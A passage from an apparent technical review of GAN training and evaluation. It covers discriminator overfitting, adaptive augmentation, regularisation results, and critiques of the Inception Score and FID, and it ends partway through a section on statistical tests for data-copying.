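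The drawback is that $r_t$ measures how well the discriminator separates real images from generated ones, not whether it has memorised the training set. If a generator still produced blurs, any competent discriminator would give every real face a positive score, including faces it had never processed, so $r_t$ would be 1 while $r_v$ was 0. A high $r_t$ is therefore a sign of overfitting only when the generated images are good enough that telling them from real ones takes more than general knowledge of faces. BigGAN's 98% accuracy on training images corresponds to an $r_t$ of 0.96, but that figure alone would not have revealed the poor validation result. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) repeats Karras and colleagues' description of both measures as "plausible heuristics", which seems about right.

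### Altering images without teaching the generator to alter them

The standard remedy for overfitting in an image classifier is augmentation, which means training it on randomly rotated, shifted or recoloured copies of the images so that it cannot rely on exact pixels. If only a GAN's real images are augmented, the generator learns to imitate the altered images, so noisy copies in the training set lead to noisy output, a problem called *leaking*.

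An earlier method, balanced consistency regularisation, penalises the discriminator if it scores an image and its altered copy differently. This can also cause leaks, because a discriminator that gives shifted and unshifted images the same score does not penalise the generator for producing shifted ones. When Karras and colleagues tried the method with shifts only, the generated faces varied in position, and the average of 10,000 of them was visibly blurrier than the average real face.

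Their own method alters every image that reaches the discriminator, real or generated, with the same random procedure, in both the generator's and the discriminator's training steps. Every alteration must be differentiable because the generator's gradient has to pass back through it to the clean generated image. Three other groups arrived at the same core idea independently in 2020, including Zhao and colleagues, whose version is called differentiable augmentation, or DiffAugment.

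This can work even though the discriminator hardly ever receives a clean photograph, as long as the alteration can be undone for the *distribution* of images. That is a weaker requirement than undoing it for each image. For example, setting images to black 90% of the time destroys the blackened images, but anyone with a large sample of the results could discard the black ones and recover the original distribution from the remaining tenth.

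Rotation by a random multiple of 90 degrees makes a good worked case. Let the augmentation rotate an image with probability $p$, choosing 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal chance, and leave it alone otherwise. If a share $q$ of the images faces a given way beforehand, the share afterwards is

$$q' = (1-p)\,q + \frac{p}{4}$$

Real faces are all upright. At $p = 0.8$, 40% of them are still upright after augmentation, and each of the other three orientations has 20%. A generator that made every face lie on its left side would produce 40% left-lying faces and 20% upright ones after the same augmentation, so the discriminator could tell the difference. The generator can match the real distribution only by making upright faces. At $p = 1$, every orientation has 25% whatever the generator does, so training no longer favours upright faces.

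The formula also shows why values of $p$ just below 1 are risky. Augmentation shrinks any difference in orientation between real and generated images by the factor $1-p$. At $p = 0.85$ only 15% of the difference remains, and a discriminator that learns from finite batches may not detect it. In the experiments, generated images always had the right orientation while $p$ stayed below about 0.85, but above that they sometimes had a wrong one. Karras and colleagues took 0.8 as a practical limit.

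The operation $\mathcal{T}$ turns a distribution of images into the distribution of altered images. The goal of training is $\mathcal{T}p_g = \mathcal{T}p_{\text{data}}$, or equivalently $\mathcal{T}(p_g - p_{\text{data}}) = 0$. If $\mathcal{T}$ is invertible, it maps only zero to zero, so $p_g$ must equal $p_{\text{data}}$. Karras and colleagues showed that many common alterations are invertible, some of them only if the procedure skips them part of the time, and that a fixed sequence of invertible alterations is also invertible. Like the general theorem on GANs, this result describes the optimum, which real training with finite data may not reach.

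### Setting the strength

The full procedure had 18 alterations, and they kept the 12 that move, rotate, scale, flip or recolour the image. Each is applied with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Even at $p = 0.2$, only about 7% of images receive none of the 12.

The right $p$ depends strongly on the amount of data. With 2,000 faces, strong augmentation gave the best results, and most of the benefit came from the geometric changes. With 10,000, high values helped less. With 140,000, every category of alteration made FID worse. A fixed $p$ was also too strong early in training and too weak later, so they let a controller adjust it:

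1. Start with $p = 0$, which means no augmentation.
2. After every four batches, compute $r_t$ on the real images in them.
3. If $r_t$ is above 0.6, raise $p$ by a small fixed amount. If it is below, lower $p$ by the same amount, but never below zero.

They set the step size so that $p$ could rise from 0 to 1 over about 500,000 images, or roughly 0.0005 per adjustment. They also tried $r_v$ as the signal. With either signal, the controller beat the best fixed $p$ they found by searching.

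With 2,000 training faces, the controller had raised $p$ almost to 1 by the end of training, past the safe range, and FID began to worsen once $p$ passed about 0.5. The alterations were evidently too weak for so little data.

### How much it helped

With ADA, training on FFHQ converged at every training set size from 5,000 faces up. According to the abstract, ADA often matches StyleGAN2's results with a tenth of the images. This held for small training sets, where 1,000 faces with ADA gave a better FID than 10,000 without it. The reduction in images was smaller for larger sets. ADA with 5,000 faces beat StyleGAN2 without ADA on 30,000, but ADA with 30,000 only roughly matched StyleGAN2 without ADA on 70,000.

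The gains also appeared on datasets that were small to begin with. Because FID is unreliable on small datasets, Karras and colleagues also reported the kernel inception distance, a related score without FID's sample-size bias. Multiplied by 1,000, this score fell from 89.76 to 2.88 on 1,944 crops of breast-tissue images and from 9.62 to 1.16 on 4,739 pictures of dogs.

On CIFAR-10, ADA lowered the FID of the class-conditional model from 6.96 to 3.49, and changes to the architecture lowered it further to 2.42. The previous record was 5.59. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* concludes that CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, is a limited-data benchmark. Those scores use the training images as the reference. The paper also reports FID between 10,000 generated and 10,000 validation images, the protocol of the parallel papers, and gets 6.54 against 8.30 and 8.49 for two of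 them. It therefore still scores better than both on held-out images, although all the numbers are higher because the samples are smaller.

### Why did regularising BigGAN make it worse?

If overfitting ruins training, regularising the discriminator should help. The most serious objection to this view is that regularisation made BigGAN worse. Brock and colleagues found that a strong R1 penalty cut the model's Inception Score by 45%, and that dropout also hurt performance.

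Much of it dissolves once penalties and augmentation are compared on the same data. StyleGAN2's usual training already includes an R1 penalty, here with a strength of 1, and the discriminator overfitted anyway. Karras and colleagues then tuned a range of other remedies on faces. These are some of the mean FIDs over three runs:

| Change to StyleGAN2 | 2,000 faces | 10,000 faces | 140,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
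| None | 78.80 | 30.73 | 3.66 |
| Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty | 79.19 | 35.68 | 6.54 |
| Spectral normalisation | 88.71 | 38.58 | 4.60 |
| Dropout, with the controller setting its strength | 67.23 | 23.33 | 4.16 |
| ADA | 16.49 | 8.29 | 3.88 |

The gradient penalty and spectral normalisation made results worse at all three dataset sizes. Dropout helped somewhat with few faces but reduced quality with many. This agrees with Brock and colleagues' finding that these methods constrain the discriminator without making it generalise. The BigGAN experiments therefore did not test what happens when regularisation reduces memorisation.

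Narrowing the discriminator's layers did not prevent overfitting either, and it was generally harmful, including with small training sets. Zhao and colleagues had found that a smaller BigGAN did better on a tenth of CIFAR-10, but they shrank both networks and started from a different model. In both studies, augmentation helped far more than cutting capacity, probably because it leaves the discriminator's capacity intact while making each image much harder to memorise, since the discriminator is shown a different version every time.

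Dataset size also explains some of the disagreement. ADA made the model trained on 140,000 faces slightly worse, and with 200,000 cat images it raised FID from 7.98 to 9.22. When images are plentiful, interfering with the discriminator does more harm than good. It's less clear whether ImageNet counts as plentiful, because it has 1.28 million photographs but only about 1,300 per class, against 5,000 in CIFAR-10, which behaved like a small dataset. Karras and colleagues didn't train on ImageNet, but Zhao and colleagues found that differentiable augmentation improved BigGAN on the whole dataset, to an FID of 6.80. So a remedy for overfitting can help even there, though much less than it does on a few thousand images.

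The two camps may also be describing different failures. BigGAN collapsed suddenly, whereas StyleGAN2's FID on small subsets fell and then gradually rose. Evidence that memorisation causes the gradual worsening does not show that it causes the sudden collapse, and BigGAN failed in half of the NVIDIA runs, which suggests that it has other sources of instability.

### What theory says, and what it suggests

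Ni and Koniusz (2024), in *CHAIN*, start from a bound on how far a trained GAN can fall short. Let $p_g$ be the distribution of the trained generator, and let $d_H$ be the distance between two distributions as the discriminator measures it: the largest difference in average score that any network of the discriminator's design, $h \in H$, can produce between them. The generalisation error $\epsilon$ is how much further $p_g$ lies from the true distribution than the best generator of the same design would. Building on earlier work, they state that

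$$\epsilon \;\le\; 2\,\sup_{h \in H}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat p_{\text{train}}}[h]\Big| \;+\; 2\,\sup_{h \in H}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{p_g^*}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat p_g}[h]\Big|$$

where $p_g^*$ is the generator distribution that best fits the training set, $\hat p_g$ is a finite sample of generated images, and $\sup$ means the largest value over all the networks in $H$.

The first term is the largest generalisation gap that any discriminator of this design could have. It is large if some such network can score the training images high and other images from the source low. This gives some theoretical support to the view that discriminator overfitting is harmful, but the support is limited because the inequality is only an upper bound. A large gap allows the generator to be poor but does not force it to be, so BigGAN's large gap and excellent images for its time are consistent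 with the theory.

Making $H$ smaller shrinks the gap, but it also makes $d_H$ less sensitive to differences between distributions. Ni and Koniusz warn that if the scores of real and generated images come too close, the discriminator struggles to separate them. This trade-off seems very similar to the one Brock and colleagues encountered.

They then derive a second bound in terms of a network's weights $\theta$:

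$$\epsilon \;\le\; 2\omega\big(\lVert \nabla_\theta \rVert + \lVert \tilde\nabla_\theta \rVert\big) + 4R\Big(\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\omega^2}, \frac{1}{n}\Big) + \omega^2\big(|\lambda_{\max}| + |\tilde\lambda_{\max}|\big)$$

$\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to its weights, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of that output, also with respect to the weights. A tilde marks the same quantities on generated images, $\omega$ is any positive number, and $R$ shrinks as the number of training images $n$ grows. The formula is a reason to use more data, smaller weights and, above all in their reading, smaller gradients with respect to the weights.

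Their method, CHAIN, applies this through normalisation. Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its mean and spread over a batch, helps many networks generalise, but designers usually leave it out of discriminators because it makes GANs worse. Ni and Koniusz trace this to exploding gradients. Subtracting the mean can turn similar features into unrelated ones, and dividing by a very small spread magnifies small differences. CHAIN replaces the subtraction with a mild penalty on the mean and rescales features in a way that never magnifies them. It treats real and generated batches separately, which brings their statistics closer together. It also mixes normalised with unnormalised features, in a proportion that rises when $r_t$, the average sign of the scores on real images, passes a threshold.

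They report better results than earlier methods for countering discriminator overfitting, both on data-limited versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and on twelve small datasets. This weakens the idea that regularising a discriminator must reduce sample quality, at least when data are scarce.

*Deceive D* (2021) keeps the controller but uses it to pass off some generated images as real, which makes it harder for the discriminator to become confident. This improved StyleGAN2 on 5,000 FFHQ faces, though the controller was less steady with 1,000. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (Nowinowski and Krawiec, 2026) changes the generator's training instead. It adds a term to StyleGAN2 with ADA that pulls the generator's images towards those of a running average of its own past weights, and this lowered FID on FFHQ from 4.00 to 3.50. The term is meant to counter the tendency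 of the two networks to cycle instead of converging, so some instability seems to remain after augmentation has dealt with overfitting.

### Large adversarial models in 2025 and 2026

Recent large models keep many of these tools, but they offer little direct evidence about overfitting. Hyun and colleagues trained their 602-million-weight ImageNet GAN with differentiable augmentation and with penalties that approximate R1. For each image they add faint noise and penalise the discriminator for any change in its score:

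$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\big\lVert D(x) - D(x + \varepsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.01. They apply this to real and generated images alike. After 40 passes through the dataset they made the penalty 100 times stronger, and FID went from 2.96 to 2.18 over the next 20 passes. They did not run the same stretch with the old setting, so the improvement may owe more to the extra training than to the penalty.

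Their FID fell steadily through the first 40 passes, without the late rise seen with the small FFHQ subsets. But the discriminator was shown each photograph only about 60 times in the whole run, against more than 500 for BigGAN, so it had much less chance to memorise them. They removed several other ingredients to test their effect, but not the augmentation or the penalties. Their experiments therefore do not show whether a GAN of this size needs protection against overfitting.

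*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) came closer to testing this view. It used an adversarial loss alone to turn a large text-to-image diffusion model, which builds an image over many steps, into a one-step generator. Its discriminator takes features from a frozen, pretrained vision network, mixes them in a random way that stays fixed during training, and scores the result with small trainable networks.

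Training improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse, which looked like discriminator overfitting. The standard remedies, DiffAugment and ADA, did little about the late decline. The best FID was 14.54 without augmentation, 14.46 with DiffAugment and 14.38 with ADA. Drawing a new random mixing every 5,000 steps lowered the FID to 12.08 and largely removed the decline.

Further tests supported their diagnosis. With the original mixing, the discriminator scored real images about 5 points above generated ones. When they replaced only the mixing with a new one, the difference dropped to about zero at every checkpoint they tried. The discriminator had become tied to the mixing used in training, not necessarily to the photographs. Heavy memorisation of the photographs is also unlikely because, at 64 images per step, 40,000 steps cover the 500,000 training images only about five times.

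The ROAD result is a reason to be cautious about $r_t$. The ADA controller treats a large, lasting separation between real and generated scores as overfitting, but here the separation persisted for a different reason. A late rise in FID does not prove memorisation either. Neither Li and colleagues nor Hyun and colleagues scored held-out real images with their discriminators, so the published results are not enough to calculate $r_v$ for either model.

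Li and colleagues still kept strong controls on the discriminator. Training collapsed without limits, including spectral normalisation, on how sharply its trainable parts could respond to their input. They also used a version of the R1 penalty. Their discriminator gives each image many scores, one per patch, and the usual R1 penalty acts only on the average score, so sharp responses in individual patches can cancel out. Penalising each score's gradient separately improved the FID from 12.08 to 11.03. The stricter penalty made this model's images better, whereas Brock and colleagues had found the opposite with BigGAN.

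## The view that standard scores reward memorisation

The two camps disagree about the discriminator, but both judge a GAN's images by the Inception Score or FID. If a generator can score well just by memorising its training set, the evidence on either side is harder to trust. Researchers had not settled the matter when BigGAN appeared. Odena (2019), in *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks*, described "widespread disagreement about how GANs should be evaluated". Gulrajani and colleagues make the fullest case that the standard scores reward memorisation, and they built a measure that does not.

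### A model should beat its own training set

Their complaint is about benchmarks. A score with a loophole can still be informative about a finished model, provided that nobody built the model with the score in mind. Once a field competes on the score, people will find the loophole, perhaps by accident. Gulrajani and colleagues therefore ask that a useful model at least do better than the memoriser:

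$$\rho(p_{\text{data}},\, p_g) \;<\; \rho(p_{\text{data}},\, \hat p_{\text{train}})$$

Here $\rho$ is any distance between two distributions. The generator's distribution has to be closer to the true one than the training set is. This is possible in principle, because the training set contains perfect photographs but leaves out nearly everything the source could have supplied. A generator with slightly flawed images but far more variety could be closer, depending on how much weight $\rho$ gives to variety, and some distances give it almost none.

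A remark about sample size explains why. Suppose that $m$ generated images are always enough to estimate $\rho$ with an error below $\varepsilon$. Let $q$ be any distribution of images, and let $q'$ be a store of $m^2$ images drawn from $q$, from which a program returns one at random. Then

$$\big|\rho(p_{\text{data}}, q) - \rho(p_{\text{data}}, q')\big| < 2\varepsilon$$

The reasoning is the same as in the birthday problem, which asks how many people it takes before two share a birthday. If $m = 224$, then $m^2$ is 50,176, about the size of CIFAR-10's training set. A sample of 224 images contains 224 × 223 / 2 = 24,976 pairs. If the sample comes from a store of 50,000 images, each pair has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being the same image twice. The expected number of repeats is therefore about 0.5, and the chance of no repeat is about $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%.

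A sample without repeats looks exactly like 224 fresh draws from $q$, so it doesn't reveal the store. Any estimate based on it must be within $\varepsilon$ of both true distances, so those distances are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

Let $q$ be the true distribution and let the store be the CIFAR-10 training set. The distance from $q$ to itself is zero. If 224 images were enough to estimate $\rho$ to within 0.1, the memoriser would score below 0.2, so a generator that had learned something could beat it by less than 0.2.

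The remark implies that a distance that needs 10,000 images cannot detect a store of 100 million or more, but it leaves open whether the distance can detect a store of 50,000. So it does not by itself show that FID, which needs thousands of images, would miss a store of that size. It also assumes that the error is always below $\varepsilon$, which Gulrajani and colleagues concede is slightly too restrictive. It does establish that a measure needs a large sample from the generator to distinguish learning from memorisation.

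A typical generator can produce 50 million images with a reasonable amount of computation, but some distances need too many samples to be practical. Estimating the Wasserstein distance directly from images takes exponentially more samples as the number of pixels grows, and in practice the estimates favour models that generate blurry pictures.

### The independent critic

The measure that Gulrajani and colleagues propose instead is a *neural network divergence*:

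$$\rho_{\text{NN}}(p, q) = \sup_{f \in F}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p,\; x' \sim q}\big[\Delta(f(x), f(x'))\big]$$

Here $f$ is a network, the *critic*, that gives each image a score, and $F$ is the set of all networks of one chosen design. $\Delta$ is large when the critic's scores for a real image $x$ and a generated image $x'$ differ in the right direction. The critic does much the same job as a GAN's discriminator, but it is trained separately, from random weights, after the generator is finished, so its gradient never reaches the generator.

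Their working version, the CNN divergence, uses a small convolutional network on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The procedure is as follows.

1. Start a critic with random weights. It has three convolutional layers of 64, 128 and 256 channels, and a last layer that outputs one number.
2. Take 256 fresh images from the generator and a batch of real images from a held-out set. Adjust the critic to raise its average score on the real images and lower it on the generated ones, with a penalty that limits how steeply the score can change with the pixels.
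3. Repeat this 100,000 times, which uses about 25 million generated images.
4. Report the separation the critic has reached, using a running average of its weights. A larger value means the two sets are easier to tell apart.

This objective comes from WGAN-GP, a GAN variant. It keeps growing even when the two sets are easy to separate, so it still gives a useful number for a poor generator.

The critic exposes the memoriser by overfitting to its samples. In 25 million draws from 50,000 stored images, each image comes up about 500 times, so the critic can learn the images one by one and score them low. A GAN's samples are nearly all different, so the critic has to find some general flaw in them. BigGAN's discriminator also memorised its training photographs after processing each one more than 500 times. Karras and colleagues worried about this kind of overfitting in a discriminator, but in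 a critic it helps to detect memorisation by the generator.

### Which scores the memoriser wins

Gulrajani and colleagues compared the memoriser with a WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10. These are the full results, where higher is better only for the Inception Score.

| Measure | GAN | Stored training set |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against training images | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against test images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
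| CNN divergence against training images | 12.8 | 0.0002 |
| CNN divergence against test images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

The GAN has the same FID against both sets, so by that measure it shows no generalisation gap, but the memoriser scores almost seven times better on the test images. FID therefore still rewards memorisation when it is computed on held-out images. This GAN was weak by later standards, but better ones did not clearly change the result. In 2020 Karras and colleagues reported a test-style FID of 6.54 for their augmented CIFAR-10 model, still above the memoriser's 5.63, although the sample sizes may differ.

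The GAN is ahead only in the last row, by 12%. That is much more than noise, since the standard deviation was about 0.5% of the mean when Gulrajani and colleagues computed the divergence 50 times for one CIFAR-10 GAN.

They then asked how few memorised training images could outscore a GAN. They trained a WGAN-GP on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then scored its samples and random subsets of the training images against a test set.

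| Measure | Generated images it uses | Stored images needed to beat the GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 50,000 | 32 |
| FID | 50,000 | 1,024 |
| CNN divergence, narrower critic | 25 million | 32,768 |
| CNN divergence | 25 million | more than 1 million |

A generator that only repeated 32 photographs beat a trained GAN on the Inception Score. A generator that repeats $n$ images can score at most $n$, and it gets close to $n$ if the classifier confidently gives each image a different label. So 32 varied photographs can score up to 32.

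The comparison assumes that the GAN can generate many different images. Gulrajani and colleagues expected at least about 100,000, based on *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017). That paper applies the birthday arithmetic in reverse, using near-duplicates in a batch of generated images to estimate how many different images the generator can make. For two of its smallest models, a batch of 400 contained duplicates at least half the time, which suggests roughly 115,000 different images or fewer if all are equally likely.

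FID and the Inception Score use the same number of generated images, yet the memoriser needs a store 32 times as large to win on FID, so the design of the measure matters as well as the sample size. For critics, the relevant design feature is the number of weights. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) proves that a network with $P$ weights cannot distinguish a distribution from a store of about $P/\varepsilon^2$ images drawn from it, up to logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference that matters. Giving the network more samples does not help, because the limit comes from its capacity.

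The published design implies about a million weights for the full critic and roughly 65,000 for the narrower one, which has a quarter of the channels in each layer. The full critic needed a store of more than 1 million, and the narrower one needed 32,768. These are about the sizes the theorem would suggest, though two data points, one of them only a lower bound, do not confirm a law. A critic with ten million weights would presumably penalise even larger stores.

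However, enlarging the critic to catch larger stores of memorised examples also makes it easier for the critic to memorise the test set. Ni and Koniusz describe the same trade-off for discriminators, and *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) analyses it.

### Measuring the gap during training

The idea of a separate critic for evaluation was not new. In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) used an invertible generator, for which one can compute the exact probability of any image. They trained the same design on small pictures of celebrity faces both by maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of the training images, and as a Wasserstein GAN.

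Alongside each generator, they trained an independent critic to separate validation faces from generated ones. They then applied that critic, without further training, to the training faces and a separate test set. If the generator had learned only what faces have in common, both sets should have been equally far from the generated images. Instead, the training faces were much closer than the test faces for both kinds of training. The test faces were slightly closer than the validation faces, as expected, because the critic had overfitted a little to the validation faces it was trained on.

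For the GAN-trained generators, exact probabilities showed no such sign, since the curves for training and validation images overlapped. Danihelka and colleagues also found that these generators could gradually get worse on the validation set, which is overfitting in the strict sense, and warned that looking at the samples could then mislead.

Gulrajani and colleagues had two reservations about this design. The critic trained against validation images only, so the distances to the three sets are different kinds of estimate, and the bias in each is hard to determine. The critic also trained continuously alongside the generator, so some of its behaviour could be due to its training history. They avoided both problems by training a new critic from scratch for every measurement and every set of real images.

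They applied this to a GAN with 18 million weights, about a ninth of BigGAN's, trained on 50,000 ImageNet photographs at 32 by 32 pixels. Every 2,000 iterations they computed the CNN divergence against two different sets of 10,000 held-out images and one set of 10,000 training images. Because the sets were the same size, small-sample bias cannot explain a gap between their scores. The full set of measurements required 300 critics.

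All three curves fell throughout training. The two held-out curves agreed closely, so the choice of test images made almost no difference. The training curve ended well below both, which means the generator's images were harder to distinguish from the photographs it had trained on than from new photographs of the same kind.

Gulrajani and colleagues call this overfitting. Under Adlam and colleagues' stricter definition, it is only a generalisation gap, because the held-out divergence never rose. Stopping this GAN early because of the gap would have produced a model that also did worse on held-out images. The experiment supports the measure more than it counts against the GAN.

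### A leak inside the Inception Score

The Inception Score has a further problem on ImageNet that does not depend on the generator. Its classifier learned from ImageNet's training photographs, so it is more confident about those than about other photographs of the same things, and higher confidence raises the score. Brock and colleagues measured this effect by scoring real images. They also recorded the highest Inception Score BigGAN could reach when they restricted its latent vectors to values near zero, which improves individual images but makes the set less varied.

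| Image size in pixels | Real training images | Real validation images | BigGAN's highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 233 | 166 | 206 |
| 256 × 256 | 377 | 234 | 291 |
| 512 × 512 | 348 | 241 | 275 |

At the smallest size, a generator that replayed the training set would score 233, while a perfect generator producing new photographs from the same source would score about 166. A poor GAN therefore can't explain this gap, as one could argue it did in the CIFAR-10 comparison, and no improvement in generating new photographs would close it.

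The leak also affects how to read published results. In their introduction, Brock and colleagues compare the previous best Inception Score of 52.5 with "233 for real data", which is the score of the training photographs. For their own comparisons, they used the validation score and reported the FID at the setting where BigGAN's Inception Score matched it.

BigGAN's highest Inception Scores are above those of real validation images at all three image sizes, and a deeper version of the model reached 253 at 128 by 128 pixels, more than the training photographs. These scores do not show that the generated images are more realistic than photographs. At the same size, the setting that gave BigGAN its highest Inception Score worsened its FID from 8.7 to 25, because variety had collapsed. A model that receives the class label can get a high Inception Score with very little variety inside each class,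 since the formula measures variety only across labels.

CIFAR-10 escapes this particular leak, because the classifier did not train on its images. The memoriser wins there anyway.

### Objections

Defenders of FID could answer that it does change in response to copying if computed properly. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, tested this without a GAN by replacing a growing share of the images in sets of real images with training images. They then measured the difference between each set's score against validation images and its score against training images. For FID, this difference grew with the share of copies, while the Inception Score failed the test.

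FID can therefore detect copying, but benchmarks use it to rank models. On CIFAR-10 the memoriser shows a clear gap between its training and held-out scores, yet its FID is better than the GAN's against both sets. Gulrajani and colleagues argue that if storing the training set is nearly optimal even on held-out images, it is unclear what a researcher would gain by reducing the gap.

The CNN divergence's most serious weakness is its small test set. The generator can supply 25 million images but CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so the critic processes each test image more than 2,500 times. The critic can then memorise individual test images, which makes every generator look worse than it is.

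To find out whether this bias changes the ranking of models, Gulrajani and colleagues split the small ImageNet photographs into 50,000 for training, 10,000 for a small test set and 1.29 million for a large one. They trained 64 GANs with randomly chosen settings and scored each against both test sets. The two scores were strongly correlated, which suggests that the bias matters little when comparing one GAN with another. But the experiment included only GANs, so it did not test the comparison on which the argument rests, between a GAN and a store of images.

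The ranking also breaks down when the held-out set is too small. Im, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs With Divergences Proposed for Training*, trained critics on bedroom photographs with either 300 or 90,000 validation images and counted how often the two agreed. Critics with a least-squares objective agreed 88% of the time. Critics with the Wasserstein objective, which the CNN divergence uses, agreed only 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A test set of 10,000 is much larger than 300, but the method would need checking before it is used on a very small dataset.

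The next objection is that a critic resembles a discriminator, so it may favour models that learned from one. Im and colleagues tested for the narrowest form of this bias, in which a critic favours GANs trained with its own loss. They trained GANs with three different losses, scored them all with critics built on the same losses, and found no such bias. On CIFAR-10, for example, the GAN trained with the least-squares loss got a Wasserstein distance of 7.1, while the GAN trained with the Wasserstein loss got 9.9 (lower is better). The spread between runs was large, and the differences between GAN types were not statistically significant under the Wasserstein critic.

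Every model in that comparison was a GAN, so the wider question remained whether critics favour GANs over other generators. Here the evidence of Gulrajani and colleagues is less comfortable. They scored three kinds of model on CIFAR-10 by test-set CNN divergence:

| Model | CNN divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 12.97 |
| Stored training set | 14.62 |
| PixelCNN++, which generates one pixel at a time | 16.17 |
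| Variational autoencoder, trained to reconstruct images from a code | 18.11 |

Only the GAN scored better than the memoriser. Gulrajani and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because its training objective is close to the measure. The other two models were trained by maximum likelihood, and Danihelka and colleagues had already found that GAN training and maximum likelihood can produce very different models from the same network. Their GAN-trained generators gave real faces a lower probability than a model that treats all pixel values as equally likely.

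The search was also uneven, since the GAN's figure is the best of 64 models with randomly chosen settings, while each rival had 10 models with its developers' published settings. The table therefore shows that some GAN can beat the memoriser under this measure, but it is weak evidence that GANs generalise better than likelihood-based models.

Critics do match human judgements of image quality. Im and colleagues asked volunteers which of two sets of 100 generated images looked more realistic. The Wasserstein critic matched their choice on 128 of 131 pairs, and the Inception Score matched it on 113. But this test cannot detect memorisation, because a memorised training photograph also looks realistic to volunteers.

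A neural network divergence also depends on its implementation. FID applies a formula to the output of one fixed network, but a neural network divergence requires a training run, so its value can change with the architecture, the learning rate, the software framework or even the driver version. The small variation over 50 repeats shows that one implementation is stable on one model, but not that two laboratories' implementations would agree. In the repeat test, a CIFAR-10 GAN had a mean divergence of 5.51 from the training set, against 12.8 for the GAN in the main comparison, and a reader cannot tell whether the difference comes from the GAN or the set-up. Gulrajani and colleagues published their code and insisted that everyone use the same implementation if such a score ever became a benchmark. They presented the CNN divergence as a testbed and did not propose it as the new standard.

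They also acknowledge that their criterion has a limited scope. Some people train generative models to extract useful descriptions of images, such as the pose of an object, and do not need new samples. For them, a model that stores its training set may be acceptable, and the requirement to beat the memoriser is irrelevant.

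## How a held-out set can tell copying from a good fit

Computing a neural network divergence requires a full training run for every set of real images, and its value combines copying with every other flaw in the generator. Simpler tests try to isolate copying by comparing generated images with training and held-out images. A generator that has learned only what images from its source have in common should produce images about as close to held-out photographs as to training photographs, whereas one that copies produces images closer to the training photographs. Deciding how large a difference indicates copying is difficult, and some tests in use give the same result for a generator that copies and for one that has never processed the training set.

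### The gap between two distances

The simplest test subtracts one distance from another:

$$\text{gap} = \hat\rho(S_g, S_{\text{val}}) - \hat\rho(S_g, S_{\text{train}})$$

Here $S_g$ is a set of generated images, $S_{\text{val}}$ and $S_{\text{train}}$ are equally large sets of held-out and training images, and $\hat\rho$ is any estimate of the distance between two sets. FID, the Wasserstein distance, the kernel maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier all detected the copies that Xu and colleagues mixed into sets of real photographs. Kernel MMD compares the average similarity within two sets to the average similarity between them. The classifier pools equal numbers of real and generated images and uses each image's closest neighbour in the pool to guess whether the image is real or generated. It is right half the time if the two sets match, and never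 right if the generator has reproduced every real image exactly.

They then trained two early GANs, DCGAN and WGAN, on sets of about 180,000, 2,000 and 10 CelebA faces. The training and held-out curves for MMD and nearest-neighbour accuracy almost coincided, except with 10 faces. For the largest training set, this is weak evidence against copying because each measurement used only 2,000 real faces. Even if the generator only copied, the original of any given sample would be among those 2,000 only about 1% of the time. The result for 2,000 training faces is more informative because the comparison could include nearly the whole training set.

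### Counting how often a generated image is closer

A gap between two distances doesn't come with a scale, so it is unclear whether a gap of a given size could be chance. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. For every generated and every held-out image, they measure the distance to the nearest training image. Let $B$ be that distance for a random generated image and $A$ for a random held-out one. Then

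$$\Delta = \Pr(B > A)$$

is ½ if generated images lie as far from the training set as fresh real ones do. If $\Delta$ is well below ½, the generated images are systematically too close, which Meehan and colleagues call data-copying.

Suppose three generated images lie at distances 1, 2 and 4 from their nearest training images, and three held-out images at 3, 5 and 6. Of the nine possible pairs, the generated distance is larger in only one (4 against 3), so the estimate of $\Delta$ is 1/9. To judge whether this could be chance, the test takes the number of such pairs, $U$, and subtracts the value expected when $\Delta$ is ½. It then divides by the standard deviation. With $m$ generated and $n$ held-out images,

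$$Z_U = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}} = \frac{1 - 4.5}{\sqrt{9 \times 7 / 12}} \approx -1.5$$

This example is only an illustration, because it has three images on each side and the normal approximation needs more than 20. For a sample this small, we can count the probability exactly. Six distances can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those give a $U$ of 1 or less, so chance would produce a result this low 10% of the time.

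$Z_U$ measures the strength of the evidence for copying rather than the amount of copying. The formula is equivalent to $(\Delta - ½)\sqrt{12mn/(m+n+1)}$, so the same $\Delta$ of 1/9 would give about −9.5 with 100 images in each sample. Two models' values are comparable only if the sample sizes match.

A generator may also copy some kinds of image and do badly on others. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the images into cells by clustering the training set, compute $Z_U$ in each cell, and average:

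$$C_T = \frac{\sum_\pi P_n(\pi)\, Z_U(\pi)}{\sum_\pi P_n(\pi)}$$

where $P_n(\pi)$ is the share of held-out images in cell $\pi$, and the sum covers the cells with enough generated images.

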